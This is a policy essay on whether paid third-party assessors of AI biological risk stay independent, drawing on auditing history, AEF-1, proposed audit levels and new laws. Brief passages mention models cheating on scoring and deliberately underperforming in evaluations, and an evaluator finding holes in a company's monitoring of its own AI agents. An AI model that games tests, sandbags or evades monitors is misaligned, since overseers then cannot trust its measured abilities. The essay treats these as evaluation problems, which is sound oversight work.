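In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during this period. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose to Moody's level. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, because it expected larger fees or the borrower was weaker. The rise is hard to explain without the change in who paid, but it does not prove that the later ratings were wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before.

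Duflo and colleagues mention two studies of more recent ratings. One found that an agency paid by borrowers and another paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the first agency had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex bundles of debt was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. A small AI assessor may not have a second team, and the people who negotiate access to a model may also write the report.

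Financial auditing shows how hard the problem is to fix while the inspected party still pays. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. According to Brundage and colleagues, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for audit work and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly auditing arrangements it had helped to design. SecureBio risks a milder version of this conflict by supplying developers with lists of dangerous topics.

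The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

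The law changed many things at once for almost every public company, so its effect is hard to isolate because there is no natural comparison group. Brundage and colleagues think it reduced some conflicts between consulting and auditing but left auditors dependent on their clients. They also note that the oversight body's inspectors keep finding careless audits that follow the checklist and risk missing larger problems.

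### How biological testing differs

Gujarat's auditors compared a measurement with a legal limit. Biological assessors have no such limit, and Brundage and colleagues observe that organisations define dangerous abilities differently and often don't state the criteria for passing a test. An assessor can therefore favour the client without falsifying anything, by calling a set of refusals "relatively robust". This bias is also harder to detect, because favourable wording leaves no pattern like the suspicious cluster of readings just below the legal limit that helped expose Gujarat's auditors.

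Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because the developer decides whether they can. In Gujarat, audited factories had no such choice about the colleges' visits. In principle, a biology test of an AI model should be easier to re-check than a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can store the exact version of a model and let a second assessor run the same questions a month later. The second assessor would also need the original settings, since Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in set-up can change the results.

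If nobody re-checks a report, people may discover an error only after a disaster. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the company's 737 MAX on behalf of the American regulator. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of those employees felt undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Their concerns received wide attention only after two crashes killed 346 people. A mistaken reassurance about biological weapons might go unnoticed for longer, because attacks are rare.

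AI developers also face much less pressure to accept an audit than factories in Gujarat, which risked closure and losing their water and electricity if they refused. Developers mostly volunteer for outside assessment, so they can stop inviting an assessor they dislike. Assessors have few developers to work for, which makes each one more important to them. Brundage and colleagues blame the Enron and Wirecard scandals partly on auditors' dependence on a small number of large clients.

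#### Reasons to expect less bias

The small number of biosecurity assessors might help keep them honest. A developer that dislikes SecureBio's findings can't choose from dozens of rivals, as a factory in Gujarat could. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Having few assessors is probably weaker protection in AI, because a developer can also decide to use no outside assessor.

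Many biosecurity assessors also care deeply about preventing pandemics, which makes it very unlikely that they would invent results, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. That concern protects less reliably against softly worded findings, because assessors who think their work is vital have a strong reason to keep their access. It could also bias them the other way, since people who fear engineered pandemics, and whose donors share that fear, may find an ambiguous result more alarming than it is. Readers should allow for both biases, though only softly worded findings serve the developer.

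The strongest reason for optimism is that an AI developer can benefit from an accurate assessment even when the results are bad. A factory in Gujarat gained nothing from an accurate reading that showed it was breaking the law. A developer needs to know what its model can do in order to build suitable safeguards, so it would be foolish to pay for false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in computer security, where companies hire experts to break into their systems so that they can fix the weaknesses. Those experts also work for the company they inspect, but the company would get little for its money if they found nothing.

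This argument applies mainly to what an assessor tells the developer in private. The developer may want a frank private report and a mild public one. Drug companies are in a similar position, because they need to know whether a drug works but benefit from controlling how the results are presented. Drug trials therefore seem the closest of these comparisons, and they suggest that readers should worry less about invented scores than about missing reports, selective comparisons and generous summaries.

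#### What Gujarat's figures would mean for a reassuring report

The Gujarat figures can still serve as a pessimistic case for the earlier example, in which readers start with a 30% chance that a model gives serious uplift and an honest reassuring report lowers it to 9%. If assessors turned 65% of their alarms into reassurances, as Gujarat's auditors did with violations under the old system, a reassuring report would lower the chance only to about 24%.

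In Gujarat's reformed system, auditors still hid about one violation in seven. The equivalent figure for AI would be about 13%, so the report would regain most of its value. Biosecurity assessors probably tone down far fewer warnings than auditors did under the old Gujarat system, but nobody has measured how many.

#### Changing who pays

Brundage and colleagues consider other ways to fund AI auditors, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and fees from customers in high-stakes sectors. They do not yet recommend any of these because there is limited evidence of how well they work. Payment by insurers is appealing because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, insurers have no history of claims involving biological weapons against which to check an assessor's judgement.

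Paying from a central pool is the option closest to what worked in Gujarat, but the payment method was only part of that reform. Duflo and colleagues think that if factories had still chosen their auditors, they could have shopped for a favourable one even with payment from a pool. AI developers could do the same if they contributed to a pool but still decided which assessors could test their models.

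## Which rules would make a paid assessor independent, and who follows them?

The reform in Gujarat worked partly because factories no longer chose their own auditors. No current rule for biology assessors seems to take that choice away from AI developers. Existing rules mostly cover what happens after a developer picks an assessor, such as what must be disclosed and how far the developer may edit the assessor's report. Assessors wrote the most detailed of these rules for themselves, and no outside body seems to check whether they comply.

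### AEF-1, the assessors' own standard

AEF-1 is the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues list the founders as Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI (Brundage's own organisation), SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. A founder has not necessarily adopted the standard, but SecureBio says it has and explains how it meets each of the five parts. SecureBio is the only founder among the firms that Anthropic and OpenAI credit for their biology tests. The others include Deloitte, Signature Science, Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics.

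The first part concerns access. SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge some ability, it says so in its report. The developer can refuse the request, so this part keeps readers from trusting the results too much but does not get the assessor more evidence.

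The part on conflicts of interest covers SecureBio's funding rules, such as its refusal to accept payment that depends on results. SecureBio's account of the standard includes no limit on how much of an assessor's income may come from one developer.

Under the part on analytic autonomy, the assessor chooses the methods, interprets the results and writes the report. Brundage and colleagues describe this as freedom to decide what to measure, how to draw out the ability being tested and what counts as success. Otherwise, a developer could insist on a pass mark that its model was sure to meet. This part also covers the developer's check for confidential business information.

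The last two parts cover openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. On methods, SecureBio promises to name the tests, settings, model versions and dates, and to say which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. On sensitive information, its rule is that developers may not redact unfavourable findings.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also requires disclosure of any limits on publication, along with the assessor's identity, the scope of the work and the limits on access. METR met this requirement for GPT-5.6 Sol by noting OpenAI's right to block some conclusions. SecureBio's summary post on the same model did not meet it.

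Little except reputation enforces the AEF-1 standard. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that would check whether assessments meet it, which suggests that nobody was doing so systematically in January 2026. SecureBio keeps a dated log of changes to its principles, so readers could notice if it weakened them, but the log would not show whether SecureBio had followed them.

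When AEF-1 conflicts with a nondisclosure agreement, an assessor will usually follow the agreement, because breaking it risks a lawsuit and breaking AEF-1 risks only embarrassment. The forum recommends its standards as a baseline for drafting contracts. This would help more than public pledges, because a developer that signed a contract containing AEF-1's terms would have to honour them.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

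AEF-1 sets out how an assessor should behave but does not grade the strength of the assessor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, that do. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
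| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, full safety documents, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, decision or relevant person, including the inside of the models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
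| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer claims that its filters stop 95% of requests for dangerous help with viruses, a level 1 auditor would try the filters through an interface, read the company's account of how it got the figure, and question a few staff. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that customers face the same filters the company tested.

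An auditor at level 3 could monitor the company for years and would probably notice if it loosened the filters for one large customer. An auditor at level 4 would assume the company might be running a hidden copy of the model with no filters, and would look for it. Levels 1 and 2 are therefore suited to finding mistakes and carelessness, and only levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch deliberate deception.

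Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and placed the best practice at level 1. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and the few with privileged access mostly still worked through an interface. Assessments covered one model at one point in time and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Companies' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level 1.

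They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting secrets and agreeing on methods. No published biology assessment seems to have reached level 2 since.

These authors are not neutral about whether more auditing is needed, since several work for organisations that would carry it out, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Their scale is still useful because it requires an auditor to state what it did not check, which an assessor looking for business would rather leave out.

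#### Where a one-week biology test falls

On this scale, SecureBio's one-week test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 falls a little below level 1, or amounts to the technical half of a level 1 audit. Much of the test matches the technical side of level 1, which includes several model versions, filters that the auditor can switch off, private tests for dangerous abilities and limited red teaming, though a week is short for this level. Level 1 also covers the company itself, through written statements from staff, attestations about how the company trained the model, and interviews about who is responsible for what. SecureBio's published account covers only the model.

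SecureBio had access to a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which strengthened the technical half of a level 1 audit but did not supply the other half. Its review of Anthropic's Risk Report comes closer to a full level 1 audit because it examined the company's own argument about risk.

A one-week test can show whether certain abilities appeared under those conditions, but it can't confirm that the developer ran its own uplift trials as described or that the developer's filters work as well for paying customers as in its figures. Brundage and colleagues add that a level 1 audit will miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. This gap is serious in biology because an attacker with scientific training could spend months learning how to get good work out of a model.

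### Rules for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose independence rules for auditors that are stricter than AEF-1 as SecureBio describes it. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and other team members would disclose any they hold. People moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues accept that a long wait may be impractical because so few experts exist, and suggest that recent employees could instead work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks.

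Auditors would also avoid depending on one client for a significant share of their income. Other fields usually set this limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A biology assessor would struggle to stay under it. If its only income came from six developers in equal shares, each would supply about 17%. Grants and government contracts reduce that share, which is an advantage of SecureBio's mixed funding. The paper suggests that frontier AI may need a higher limit because the industry has so few companies.

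The rule against mixing audits with other services would cause more trouble, because a strict version would make SecureBio and Deloitte choose between helping developers and assessing their models.

That would cause problems while few people can do either job, and I would not want SecureBio to stop helping developers remove dangerous material from training data. A reasonable compromise would be for an assessor not to judge any safeguard it helped design, and to name the models concerned.

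The proposal includes standard terms of engagement and a fixed opportunity for companies to correct factual errors in a draft. The final record would include the companies' objections and the auditor's replies. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors already do.

Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbor" that would protect researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Developers could offer much of this protection themselves by promising in writing not to retaliate, but such a promise would not oblige them to invite a critical assessor back.

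The most ambitious proposed remedy is a body that audits the auditors. It would be modeled on the oversight body that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for accountants, with similar powers. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, much as engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. It would have several sources of funding, a board that several governments help to appoint, and many members from outside both AI and auditing, to keep any one government or industry from controlling it.

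The proposal is only a plan for now, because nobody can impose fines or revoke credentials without legislation. Its payment rule is also a long way from taking effect, since it requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3. Developers may therefore keep paying their assessors at the two levels that are feasible today, which include all current biology testing, although the proposal favors an alternative before the industry grows much larger.

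### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This is the clearest existing requirement to use outside evaluators, and the risks the Code covers include biological misuse.

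The duty is limited because signing the Code is voluntary and the requirement applies only if a developer can find qualified evaluators. Developers could use the shortage of biology assessors as an excuse to avoid the requirement. Brundage and colleagues note that compliance gives a company a presumption that it meets the AI Act, which is a good reason to sign, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The Code also does not explain what counts as "appropriate" access for an evaluator, so a developer could plausibly offer only a week with the safeguarded version of its model.

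The developer finds the evaluator and presumably pays it. Under the Code, developers also include available reports from outside evaluators in the model report they send to the European AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Officials may therefore see more than the public does, but how much more still depends on the evaluator's contract.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, goes further by requiring audits. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law.

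Because the developer retains the auditor, it chooses the firm and normally pays it. The audit clause does not bar the developer from hiring a friendly firm, nor does it give the auditor a right to speak publicly. Other parts of the law may address these points.

Illinois's audit also covers only a company's compliance, not the danger its models pose. If a company's framework promises an outside biology assessment before each major release, the auditor would presumably check that one took place, but would have no obvious duty to repeat it or to object that a week was too short. The audit could still be valuable for biology because it gives an outsider a reason to compare the company's promises with its records every year, which no biology assessor can now do.

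#### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act imposes a disclosure duty like the one in California's SB 53, so the contract between the developer and the assessor still determines who pays, who reads the full report, and whether the assessor may speak.

California legislators have also proposed rules for auditors. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. Enrolment is a modest step, but there is currently no public register of biology assessors.

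A scheme like SB 813 would make companies keen to take part and to pass, because a certificate that protects a company in court is worth a lot of money. If several organisations can grant the certificate and the developer chooses among them, the most lenient one may attract the most business, unless the state tracks how often each one turns applicants down. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats the designation and oversight of such organisations as a separate problem from their funding.

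### Evaluators inside the companies

The voluntary promises developers made in 2026 go further than these laws on access, though not on independence. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

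METR carried out the first one for an AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

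Both exercises produced useful findings, but neither was close to a level 2 audit, which takes months. That September, Anthropic committed to an ongoing arrangement. After Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Charnock and colleagues set out terms that can serve as a yardstick for OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research and Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty:

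- Evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- They see whatever a company employee doing similar work would see, and the company explains any refusal.
- The company may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator states whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.
- A named senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.

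Apollo's agreement meets the third condition but falls short of the second, because OpenAI limits which staff Apollo may interview and how Apollo may use what they say. An OpenAI employee doing the same work would face neither limit. Anthropic claims the right to approve reports from firms it does not know, and it would fail the third condition if it used that right to remove criticism.

None of this yet covers biology. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of a company's own AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models behave as intended. They reason, sensibly, that outsiders can hardly examine these things from a distance and that recent incidents have made them urgent. But embedded access would also let biology assessors solve problems they cannot solve through an interface.

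OpenAI reports that it fixed every weakness that four unnamed organisations found in GPT-5.6's biological and cybersecurity safeguards. An embedded biologist could check the record of those weaknesses, retry each one, and publish how many remained, without revealing how to exploit them. The biologist could also read the raw answers from an uplift trial and rescore a sample.

The White House accord of September 2026 adds a voluntary promise by the companies that signed it to use an external auditor. If they choose the auditor themselves, the promise has the same weakness as the Illinois audit, and no law requires them to keep it.

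### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have good reason to want to see a report before the public does, most obviously to guard against theft of secrets. Evaluators who work inside a company will come across sensitive information by accident, and an assessor that serves several rivals may carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues mention that thieves have already stolen research secrets from two leading AI companies.

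Security is another reason, because a report that describes an unfixed gap in a biological filter would help an attacker. Companies also worry that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit, and the work takes time from staff who would otherwise be preparing a launch.

Accuracy is the strongest of the developers' arguments, because an assessor can easily get a wrong result from a model it has worked with for only a week. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, explains that results depend heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that finishes a long task with a good harness may fail it with a poor one. OpenAI also cites work by UK AISI in which raising the model's budget tenfold improved its results on a cybersecurity task by up to 59%.

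OpenAI also lists errors that evaluators should check for:

- The model exploits a shortcut in the scoring.
- It refuses questions it could answer.
- It has seen the questions before.
- The question itself is faulty.
- The model deliberately does badly.

In one of OpenAI's examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR removed the successes that came from cheating.

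This advice applies to biology. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed SecureBio's agent tasks because of simple coding errors, so a better harness might have produced a more alarming score. Much of the guidance would also raise measured ability, which counts in OpenAI's favour because developers have more to gain from a low score on a dangerous skill.

A developer can give an assessor good advice before a test without having the right to approve the report afterward, and OpenAI's playbook does not argue for that right. It recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the model's settings, the budget, the methods and the checks for errors, as far as security and confidentiality allow. It does not ask reports to say who paid the assessor, who chose it, or whether the developer edited the text. A report could therefore follow all of OpenAI's advice and still leave readers unable to judge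 its independence, so assessors need AEF-1 as well.

Critics similarly answer that each of the other arguments supports a narrower power than the ones in OpenAI's contracts. Evaluators can work under supervision, keep sensitive material on the premises and wait before moving to a rival. A fixed delay gives the company time to repair a weakness. Ready-made contracts and a staff member responsible for the evaluators save time. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes over redactions, so that the company does not decide alone what counts as a secret.

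*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Better redaction rules would not solve this problem, because developers with that much control seldom need to redact anything.

I agree more with the critics about vetoes and with the developers about timing. A company should be able to correct facts, remove trade secrets and ask for a few weeks' delay to fix a flaw in its filters. I struggle to think of a finding about biological risk that it could fairly keep from the public entirely, though it might fairly withhold the details.

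### Common funds and full reports to a regulator

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropy has covered the funding gap so far, but the article calls it unpredictable and too small to support the number of assessments that new models will need. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding.

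The cost would be manageable. If five developers each released four major models a year, level 1 audits at the top of Brundage and colleagues' range would cost 20 × $600,000, or $12 million a year. That is less than the OpenAI Foundation's single grant to SecureBio's Detection division. Level 2 audits would cost at least $20 million a year.

The Forum is a natural choice to collect money, but it is poorly suited to deciding who receives it because its members are the companies being assessed. Its guidance also describes outside assessments as something for firms to use "where appropriate".

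*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats collecting the money, dividing it up, selecting qualified organisations and paying them as separate steps. Developers could safely take part in collecting the money, but somebody else has to handle the rest, including matching assessors with models.

Random assignment would be harder in biology than it was for Gujarat's factories. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, and some would be ruled out because they helped to build the safeguards being assessed, so there might be only one left to choose. A fund would therefore need to pay for training new assessors as well as for assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, who often have the necessary skills and would welcome the income.

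Brundage and colleagues describe the other structural reform, in which the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. A regulator with the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, could have judged whether the public summary was fair.

This arrangement suits biology unusually well, because hazardous details are a good reason to keep a report from the public but not from a government laboratory that already handles dangerous pathogens. It would also show officials whether the summary softens the full report's findings, which readers cannot check for themselves. It would help less if the assessor had softened the full report itself to stay on good terms with the company. Some assessors might even write more cautiously if they knew an official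 would read every word, and the staff who answer their questions might be more cautious too.

A regulator must also be able to understand the reports it receives. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially less. CAISI already tests some models for biological risk, so it would be the obvious American agency to receive full reports, but reports from every major developer would add a great deal to its work.
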